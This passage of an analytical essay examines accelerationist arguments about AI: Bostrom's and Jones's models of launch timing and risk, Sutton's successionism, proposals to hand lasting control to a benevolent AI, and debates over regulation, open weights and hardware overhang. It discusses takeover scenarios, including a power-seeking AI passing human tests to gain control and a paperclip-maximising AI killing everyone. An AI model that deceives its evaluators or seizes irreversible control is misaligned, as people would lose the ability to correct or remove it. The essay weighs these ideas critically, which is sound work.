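His basic model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year, whereas the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, and the model moves many of those deaths into the next few years. With the actual death rate of about 0.75%, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 6% instead of 19%. If the risk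 starts at 20%, the wait rises from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the best wait is still much longer than eight months.

The person-affecting view is also disputed. In comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another replied that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. Someone who gave even a little weight to future generations would want longer delays than those in his tables, unless other threats to humanity were growing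 quickly.

### Wealth, survival and longer lives

Accelerationists promise wealth as well as health. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction it would make sense to accept in return, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The figures here come from the 2023 working paper version by Jones. He measures the well-being of a person who consumes c as:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The parameter γ describes how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. When γ = 1, the second term becomes log c. Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. If γ is greater than 1, well-being can never exceed ū, however rich a person becomes.

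Jones first supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that society uses it. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because 10 is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States the figure is now about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. With γ = 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but facing a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be 5, which is below 6, so they should never start.

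In a second model, the risk occurs only once, when society adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if the death rate stays the same and if it halves, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

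Jones finds γ = 1 or below unappealing because it would justify almost any risk in return for unlimited wealth. With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because rich people gain little from more money. But a lower chance of dying from disease can directly offset a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe, so the case for taking large risks depends mainly on medicine. Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble because they have more to gain from higher consumption, but this assumes that the gains would reach them.

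When Jones gives much more weight to the future, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. This is because his model compares using AI now with never using it, so rejecting it would deny longer lives to every future generation. The result seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, but Bostrom's 2003 argument concerns delay, which denies longer lives only to people who die in the meantime. Jones's result is a strong argument against banning AI forever but a weak one for hurrying, and he says himself that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in August 2025, found some cases in which pausing is best. Jones's later *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025) begins with what the United States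 in effect spent to fight Covid-19.

### Objections to the argument

The argument assumes that slowing the most dangerous AI would also slow the cures. Researchers already use specialised AI to predict the shapes of proteins and look for new drugs, and few people want to stop them. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments favour AI tools over agents that act on their own. If tools could deliver most of the medical benefits, a pause on superintelligent agents would lead to far fewer than 60 million deaths a year.

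Accelerationists can reply that tools may not be enough. Curing ageing might take an AI that can run a whole research programme, and such a system would already be an agent. Bostrom also doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But he accepts that if death rates did fall quickly, there would be less reason to hurry. In one of his cases, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if death rates fall to their post-superintelligence level before the launch.

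Even if every treatment needs ten years of clinical trials, a year's delay in discovering it still delays its use by a year, and people still die as a result. But if the main obstacle is a shortage of trial places, doctors or money, faster AI would mostly lengthen the queue of untested drugs.

Consent is a more basic problem. A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, and nobody else dies if it fails. A developer that launched a superintelligent system would make that choice for 8 billion people, including healthy children who could wait for a safer one. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks most people would reject even a small chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority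 of the world's population.

People who are dying now have not consented to a delay either. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a healthier majority could outvote them. He also told a critic on the forum that studying the consequences of a choice does not settle who should make it. But many people think that exposing others to a new danger needs much more justification than failing to rescue them from one they already face. An early launch would also put everyone at risk of extinction, including people who object, whereas doctors can limit an experimental drug to patients who want it.

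All of these calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows. O'Neill and colleagues collected forecasts that range from a rise of a few percent in world output over a decade to explosive growth, with human extinction as another possibility. They also cite a survey in which 38% of computer scientists put the chance of catastrophic outcomes such as extinction at 10% or more. In Bostrom's table, raising the starting risk from 5% to 50% can change the result from launching immediately to waiting nine years.

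The benefits and risks of AI are also likely to be large or small together. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the cases where it could transform living standards. A system that could cure ageing or save 60 million lives a year would be powerful enough to be dangerous. An accelerationist who counts on such benefits therefore cannot argue that AI is safe because it will never become very powerful, and needs another reason to think the risk is small, such as evidence that developers can control very capable systems.

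## The argument that AI should succeed humanity

The argument about delay depends on what AI could do for people. Successionists, by contrast, would accept or even welcome AI as humanity's replacement. They therefore do not need to show that AI is safe for humans, which is the hardest thing for other accelerationists to show.

Successionism combines a prediction that AI will succeed humanity with a value judgement that it should. Its best-known defender, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, has mostly argued for the prediction, while philosophers have done more work on the value judgement. Either claim could be right without the other, so the two need separate treatment.

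### Who has defended it

The idea is older than the current AI boom. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to carry on human culture as our descendants and eventually to outgrow us. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that billions would die in a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. He sided with the Cosmists, though with misgivings.

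Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that humans "will not remain the crown of creation". Hendrycks and colleagues quote him as adding that this is okay, because there is grandeur in being a small part of a process that leads the universe towards greater complexity. In these remarks he accepts the change but does not call on anyone to bring it about.

Sutton has said much more. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for it. In July 2023 he gave a talk called "AI Succession", which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised in his newsletter (Clark 2023, *Import AI 340*). According to Clark, Sutton did not claim that machines would kill anyone, and he expected that humanity could arrange a "comfortable retirement" if it managed the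 transition carefully. The fullest first-hand source is Sutton's September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. Sutton also wrote the abstract for a lecture he gave in Los Angeles in February 2026.

The evidence about Larry Page, Google's co-founder, is weaker because his best-known remark comes from other people's accounts. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) repeats a Business Insider story about Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life of the future, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes witnessing such an argument, in which Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places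 the quarrel at a birthday party two years earlier. Musk is a business rival with a reason to make Page look reckless, so Tegmark's account is better evidence, although Musk had funded Tegmark's institute. None of these accounts establishes that Page wanted humans to disappear.

Musk now sounds less certain of his side. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post from 5 October 2026 in which he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. That reading fits the metaphor but doesn't strictly follow from the post, since humans could launch such a project and still exist afterwards.

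Ginevra Lily Davis is more explicit. Her essay "The Silicon Man", quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), describes humans as "an intermediary step" and holds that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton told Patel that four claims together make succession inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
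2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four on the spot. They deserve more resistance than that.

The first premise is true of the present, but Sutton needs a stronger claim. To block superintelligence, governments would only have to agree about one technology, not about how to run the world. The countries that joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987 disagreed about many other things and still phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was an easier case, since substitutes were available and cheating gave no country a decisive advantage. A ban on superintelligence would also have to hold everywhere and permanently, because a single developer's success would defeat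 it. Sutton's premise is therefore a serious objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a ten-year delay.

Humanity's ability to coordinate could also change. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit calls this a major hole in arguments that technology determines everything. He thinks the long-run trend is towards civilisation acting more deliberately, which could let it choose which technologies to develop. In practice he expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that disempowers humans. This is a reason to doubt that AI succession is inevitable, but the second group could still win.

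The second premise is the safest if it means only that somebody will build very capable machines. Sutton, once cautious about dates, had put the chance of something resembling artificial general intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. By November 2026, advances in mathematics and reasoning had convinced many insiders that superintelligence was close, according to an Axios story quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

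But developers may build such machines without working out how intelligence works. They train today's systems on huge amounts of data and cannot fully explain how those systems work. This hardly affects Sutton's prediction, but it matters for his view that people should welcome the outcome. He told Patel that the universe is moving from an age of replication, in which living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of design, in which intelligent beings understand what they make. By that standard, a trained neural network is much like a child, because the people who make it do not fully understand how it works.

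The third premise claims that superintelligence is possible and that people "won't stop" before they build it. Superintelligence is very probably possible, since nothing suggests that human ability is a natural ceiling. Whether people stop depends on their choices, and Sutton's only reason to think that they can't choose to stop is his first premise. If governments could coordinate, both the first and third premises would fail.

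The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Within human societies, the cleverest people do not generally hold the most power. Physicists, for example, work for governments run by people who could not understand their papers. Comparing species supports Sutton better, since humans decide what happens to chimpanzees. Settlers in New Zealand also hunted the moa, a family of giant flightless birds, to extinction within a couple of centuries. That makes it hard to believe a claim that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas made at a 2023 event in Toronto, described in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that there are virtually no historical cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The better objection is that developers are trying to build AI that serves people, whereas nobody designed humans to serve chimpanzees. If developers succeed, very intelligent systems could control enormous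 resources on behalf of their owners. If they fail, the fourth premise is probably right. Sutton therefore assumes that developers will fail, but whether they will is the main open question in AI safety.

Even someone who finds each premise likely should hesitate to accept the conclusion. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. At 80% each, the chance would be about 41%.

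Sutton predicts that either AI or "augmented humans", people who have enhanced themselves with technology, will succeed humanity. Many people who would hate the first outcome might welcome the second. Alexander doubts that the second would last. In Astral Codex Ten, he points out that humans have never merged with their tools, even when surgery could do it, for example by putting a gun in someone's arm. He also recalls that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens with other skills, augmented humans would be competitive only for a while.

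### From "will happen" to "should not be resisted"

In the abstract of his February lecture, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concludes that people should embrace it. The founders of e/acc likewise derive a duty from a claim of fact, in their case about thermodynamics. But an event can be inevitable without being welcome, as with a large earthquake on a known fault, which sensible people prepare for by strengthening their buildings.

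If AI succession were inevitable, trying to prevent it forever would waste effort that could go into making it go well. But people could still influence when it happened, what kind of AI took over and how it treated them. Inevitability is also a poor reason to accelerate, because succession would happen anyway.

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that he was asking how people should feel about it. He offered several reasons to feel good. Humans have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he said AI would be a triumph of that effort. He considers the arrival of designed beings comparable to the formation of stars, planets and life. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change.

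Patel replied to the last point that someone living under the tsar might also have wanted change, but would still have been wise to ask what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton did not really reply to this, and said instead that people should recognise the limits of their control and avoid feeling entitled to a future of their choosing. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because others want different futures and this leads to conflict.

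This modesty is attractive, but it counts against launching a superintelligence at least as much as it counts against stopping one. A developer who releases a system that will take over the world chooses a future for everyone else. Near the end of the interview, Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this a very important point, but he did not explain how 8 billion people could refuse the change. Any arrangement that let them refuse would look a lot like the "centralized control" he opposes. According to BetaKit, he uses that term to include letters calling for a pause, limits on computing power and efforts to align AI with people's goals.

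### The moral case for a successor

The strongest starting point for successionists is the idea that what a mind is made of does not matter morally. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would be as bad as the same suffering in a person. The charge of "speciesism" that Page reportedly made against Musk comes from animal ethics, where the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term for discounting the interests of other animals merely because of their species. Sutton has drawn a similar conclusion about machines. Rifat reports that Sutton argued at the Toronto event that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that people might come to regard some of them as citizens. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

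All this supports treating conscious machines fairly, but it doesn't show that they should succeed humanity. People who reject racism conclude that no race should dominate another, and nobody infers from this that one race should make way for another.

Some successionists therefore add that AIs would be our children. Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. Parents generally accept that their children will outlive them, hold different values and run things in their own way. But Patel pointed out that kinship is a weak reason to hand over power, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want a generation of them in charge. He suggested that parents try to give children good values without planning their careers, and that developers could do the same with AI. When Sutton asked whether there are any universal values,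 Patel replied that people raise honest children without agreeing on moral theory. The comparison with children therefore favours alignment work, which many successionists reject. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition of AI successionists, which includes the belief that it is wrong even to align AIs with human values.

The philosopher Derek Shiller made the most direct argument for replacement in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (*Bioethics*, 2017). He argues that if people can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it. He thinks people may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose, including traits that would give them better lives than humans have. If so, he concludes, humanity should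 engineer its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to those beings.

The argument has some force for anyone who thinks the best future is the one with the greatest total well-being. Suppose the resources that support 10 billion people could instead support 100 billion artificial beings, each with a life twice as good. The world with the artificial beings would contain 20 times as much well-being.

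But the example works only if humans and their successors compete for the same resources, and in the long run they hardly would. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster has 10 trillion stars. If artificial beings took all of them except the Sun and left humans the Earth, they would give up one ten-trillionth of what they could have had. So even on the total view, replacing humanity gains almost nothing over sharing the universe with it. Torres doubts that advanced beings would keep humans around once we were useless and in the way. That may well be correct, but it is a reason to avoid creating such beings, or to make sure that they care about us, rather than a reason to think replacement would be good.

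### What would be lost

Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, sorts views about it into three groups, and each judges a successor differently.

On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens causes suffering or cuts lives short. Nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children. A violent replacement, on this view, would be the worst crime in history, and no AI civilisation that followed could make up for it, however impressive. A further-loss view also counts the loss of everything that would never exist afterwards, such as future happiness, art and science, so how bad replacement would be depends heavily on whether the successor could supply those things. Some people define humanity so broadly that replacement would not count as extinction. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill,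 for example, include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours.

Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, though most want extinction to be voluntary. Traditional pro-extinctionists point to suffering or to the damage humans do to nature, so they would have little reason to welcome an AI that spread through the galaxy and suffered there. Successionists are pro-extinctionists only if they think the world would be better without humans, and the comfortable retirement Sutton describes for humanity does not require that belief.

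Nearly everyone in all three groups agrees that killing the people now alive would be terrible. Shiller's argument is partly consistent with this, since it depends on the harm to existing people being small. Slow, voluntary extinction through lower birth rates might meet that condition, but a superintelligence seizing power next year would not. The person-affecting view from the argument about delay is even harder to reconcile with successionism. If nobody is harmed by never being born, then a successor that nobody builds has lost nothing. An accelerationist therefore can't comfortably combine the argument about delay with successionism, because on this view delay matters only for the sake of existing people, whom successionists are ready to see replaced.

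Alexander tests the intuition by imagining an alien fleet that intends to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious, more advanced than humans, and have hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would side with humanity. He explains this in Astral Codex Ten by appealing to basic rights to life, liberty and property, and asks whether anyone would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He adds that if the aliens want to kill us, they are less superior than they think.

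The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in his essay "The Human Prejudice", which also imagines aliens. He rejected the idea that humans must justify their loyalty to one another to an impartial cosmic judge. People care for their own children without proving that those children are the best available, and Williams thought that being human could similarly be a reason in itself for that loyalty. Samuel Scheffler has made the related argument that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Someone who loves a language would not be consoled for its loss by learning that a richer one had replaced it.

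The usual worry about this defence is that racists can also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. That worry is fair, and it limits what the defence can justify. Partiality can justify refusing to be displaced, just as a family may keep its home even if a more deserving family wants it. It can't justify cruelty to conscious machines or creating them as slaves, so Sutton's objection to that still holds.

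The arguments so far assume that the successor would have a life worth caring about, but it might not. Bostrom has long argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and Alexander uses the standard illustration, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills everyone, turns the galaxy into paperclips, and studies physics only to make more of them. Because the AI isn't conscious, no one is left to enjoy anything.

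Alexander thinks the likely outcome is somewhere between this and a galaxy of charming robots that squabble over politics and build monuments to their ancestors. He would first want to know whether consciousness comes with any sufficiently powerful information processing or only with a small subset of it. In humans it seems closely tied to brain waves, and existing AI has nothing like them. He would also want to know whether a society of copied programs might be more like one hive mind than a nation of individuals, and whether AI would share human interests. Curiosity about physics is useful for almost any goal, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and a system optimised hard for one purpose could have no music.

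Successionists may answer that a chance at enormous value is worth taking even if the successor might turn out to be unconscious. But replacing humanity with an unconscious machine could not be undone, because nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Humans who keep control can still make way for a machine later if they become confident that it is conscious and good.

### Handover

In a handover, humanity survives but chooses to give an AI lasting control over its future. Critics sometimes confuse this with AI succession. Torres adds that many technologists reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to inherit the world, provided that these are transformed versions of themselves. Torres counts this as a form of pro-extinctionism because ordinary humans would probably not last long beside such beings. That label seems a stretch for people who simply want longer lives and better minds,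 but the distinction between new beings and altered humans is useful.

| Position | Do humans survive? | Who directs the future? | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successionism | Perhaps not | AI, for its own ends | AI is the next stage, or its lives would be better |
| Handover | Yes | AI, for humanity's benefit | A benevolent AI would decide better, or every alternative is worse |
| Transformation | In altered or digital form | Enhanced or uploaded people | Longer and richer lives |
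| Lasting human control | Yes | People, with AI's help | People should govern themselves |

The most discussed defence of handover is a 2026 essay by Alexander. He describes several versions, and an investor's newsletter, Parekh's *AI* (2026), lists five: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Night watchman" is an old name for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud, so handover need not mean that an AI runs everything. Teslo reads Alexander as favouring the God version. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

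The conclusion is hard to fault on that premise, because a being that understood everyone's interests better than they did, and cared about them completely, would presumably also know when to leave people alone. But the argument depends almost entirely on the premise, and Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that such a machine was benevolent. People would have to judge a mind far more capable than their own, and an AI that wanted power would have every reason to pass their tests.

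Teslo has other objections that would remain even if the AI were perfect. It is difficult to see what democracy would mean once a machine had the final say, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this. She also worries that people would have little left to do for one another. Some readers may accept that loss in exchange for an end to war and disease, but it would still be a loss, even if people lived comfortably.

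Many people who expect handover do not like it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it was not his preferred outcome, but that he can see no other option once superintelligence exists, and that it is better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz reaches a similar position because he thinks every alternative he has heard, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz discusses, proposes instead that people use monitoring and aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak concedes that humanity will quickly lose control on its current path, and that he has no good way to cap the rate of progress.

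Commentators disagree about whether any leading company plans a handover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea in late November 2026 after Axios reported that it was a common view inside his company. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there, has also rejected it. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Critics also cite a 2023 company slide that envisioned a "utopia ruled by God in a box", according to *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026). One slide is weak evidence of a plan, and Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval or reflected Amodei's own words.

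Part of the disagreement is over where ordinary delegation ends and succession begins. People already let software write code and fly aircraft, and Mowshowitz observes that AI will obviously be given some decision-making power. A workable test is whether people can take that power back. A city can switch off an AI that runs its traffic lights, but people could not remove an AI they had made the world's permanent ruler. By this test, a handover that went wrong might end in succession, because humans would have no way to object if the AI decided there were better uses for the Earth.

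Handover is also not especially accelerationist. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover. Alexander's version requires proof of alignment before anyone gives up control, which is a demanding condition for anyone who wants to move quickly.

### Why a successionist might prefer to go slowly

Successionists who care what the successor is like have a similar reason for patience. The writer and podcaster Daniel Faggella wants a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new capacities and forms of value. In *Richard Sutton*, an episode of his podcast subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", he presents the series as an attempt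 to sort preferable futures from the rest. He favours international coordination over a race, since racing companies would have little time to find out whether their system met his conditions.

Bostrom's calculation in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of millions of years strengthens the point. For a successionist, an unconscious successor would be as complete a loss as extinction. Raising the chance that the successor is conscious from 90% to 91% would therefore justify an equally long delay, and easily a few decades of research on consciousness, provided that nothing else destroyed civilisation in the meantime.

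Alexander reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, writing in Astral Codex Ten that the AI he could comfortably leave the future to will not appear by default. Making a successor to be proud of would take the same kind of work as making an AI that people could trust with humanity's fate, so successionists and their opponents should want much of the same research.

Successionists have a reason to hurry only if they think that value comes automatically with intelligence. Alexander quotes an e/acc website whose writers say they have no affinity for biological humans "or even the human mind structure" and have faith in the process of adaptation. If any system able to outcompete humans were bound to be conscious and worthwhile, there would be nothing to check before releasing it. A successionist who is unsure about that has as much to lose from a careless launch as anyone else.

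## The argument that restriction is more dangerous than AI

Many accelerationists want humans to survive and stay in charge, and oppose limits on AI because they expect the limits to do more harm than the technology. They can point to a long record of governments and companies abusing power, whereas no AI has taken over a country. Their case combines a fear of concentrated power with claims about open-weight models, pauses and the direction of technology. A person can accept some of these without accepting the others.

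### Concentrated power and regulatory capture

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) borrows an idea that economists draw from American Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was destroying society, while "Bootleggers" profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen casts people who fear extinction from AI as the Baptists. His Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win and end up with a government-approved cartel. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

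For example, a law might require safety tests that cost $10 million per model. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of that on testing each model, but a start-up might not have $10 million. The large company could then welcome the law even if the tests did not improve safety. Exempting small developers would remove much of the large company's advantage.

Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its supporters presented it as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", and he points out that the same banks are now much larger. But JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had already grown by buying failing rivals in 2008, which weakens the example. Still, Congress relaxed some of the rules for smaller banks in 2018, so complaints about the burden were probably partly justified.

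Even if companies exploit fears about AI, the fears may be justified. Andreessen accepts that Bootleggers can use Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists many separate questions that divide people, including whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction and whether their power is antidemocratic. Someone could answer yes to both and still think that AI might kill everyone. Andreessen thinks AI won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". If the danger from AI is zero, even a small risk of a cartel is reason enough to reject regulation, but anyone who sees some danger on both sides has to compare the two.

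Sutton objects to control more broadly. BetaKit reported that, at a 2025 conference in Edmonton, he compared calls to control AI with attempts to control people through speech restrictions, tariffs and economic sanctions. He called the arguments for the two "eerily similar" and said fear drives both. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

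Trade between strangers works like this, but it relies on courts that enforce contracts. Hendrycks also points out that humans may have little to offer superior AIs in trade. Fear can also be a good reason for a rule. Few airline passengers, for example, would object to safety rules that regulators wrote because they feared crashes.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour restrictions, share much of the worry about concentrated power. They warn that a government trying to keep AI away from terrorists might turn to intense surveillance and reserve AI for a trusted minority, which could lead to a totalitarian regime that is very hard to remove. Dictatorships have always needed huge numbers of willing officials and been vulnerable when the dictator dies, but AI could do the officials' work and would not die. The researchers also worry that companies could use AI to overpower the political system.

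They therefore propose a middle course. Under "structured access", a developer keeps a model's weights private, lets customers use the model over the internet, and verifies their identity before offering anything dangerous. A developer would have to show that a model carries minimal risk before publishing its weights, and companies would be liable for harm that their systems cause.

Liability involves little central control, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a firm worth $100 billion caused a disaster costing $1 trillion, its victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Structured access could stop a customer from building a weapon, but it leaves the developer with even more power over everyone else. The middle course therefore protects people better against terrorists than against tyrants. Hendrycks and colleagues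 would like a democratically accountable body to control any extremely dangerous systems that exist, but someone would still have to design it so that its members could not abuse it.

### Open weights

The dispute over open-weight models intensified in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using such Chinese models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

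The signatories argue that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. Outsiders cannot see how a closed model fails, and if everyone relies on a few closed models, a single breach could affect them all. When developers publish a model's weights, researchers anywhere can look for weaknesses and build safeguards. The signatories also argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models. They compare open models to open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which supports most of the internet.

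Open weights also let a law firm or hospital run a model on its own computers without sending confidential files to anyone. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* mentions sensitive data analysis and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models, and warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

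The comparison with software is limited because open-weight models are harder to inspect and repair. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of parameters. When volunteers repair a program, most users install the new version. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model and publishes a safer version, an attacker will keep the old one. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

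Dario Amodei published Anthropic's reply three days after the letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

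Each side has a commercial interest, so Andreessen's suspicion of Bootleggers applies to both. Critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition. But Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, and Andreessen's own firm invests in AI start-ups. All four signed the letter. OpenAI and Google also signed, even though they sell access to closed models and, on a simple version of the Bootlegger theory, should have wanted restrictions.

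The case for openness is strong for most models, because they could not help anyone cause a catastrophe. It is weak for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back published ones. Testing before release is a sensible way to identify the dangerous models. Its main weakness is that it has to cover every capable developer. American tests achieve little if a Chinese company releases an equally dangerous model, and Amodei accepts that effective testing would need China's participation.

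### Whether a pause would store up a jump

Suppose governments banned progress in AI for five years but chips kept improving. When the ban ended, developers could train much larger systems, and capabilities might jump. This is called a hardware overhang, and AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* treats it as a major concern about pausing, even for people who care only about safety. Safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to each new level of ability.

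Suppose, for example, that a developer always spends $1 billion on its largest training run, and the computing power (compute) that a dollar buys doubles every two years. Governments then forbid larger runs for four years. The table shows the size of the largest run, with today's as 1.

| Year | No pause | Pause, then full catch-up | Pause, then growth at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
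| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (ban ends) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

If developers catch up fully after the pause, it does not delay a system of size 4, and researchers never get to practise on one of size 2. If growth instead resumes at the old rate, every larger system arrives four years late, and safety researchers have four extra years to prepare. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists whether developers would catch up as one of the main points the argument depends on.

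In either case, a pause does not make any system arrive earlier than it otherwise would. The overhang therefore shows that a pause may gain less time than it seems to. To show that a pause does harm, accelerationists also have to argue that steady experience with improving systems is worth more than the extra years. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* criticizes people for often not making clear which of these claims they are making.

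The size of the jump depends on how quickly chips improve. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated that after a three-year pause the same money would buy 64 times as much compute, and that algorithms would also be better. That would require compute per dollar to quadruple every year. If it doubled every two years, as in the example, the same money would buy about 2.8 times as much. A ban might also slow chip improvement, since AI companies are among the biggest buyers and would have less reason to pay for better chips.

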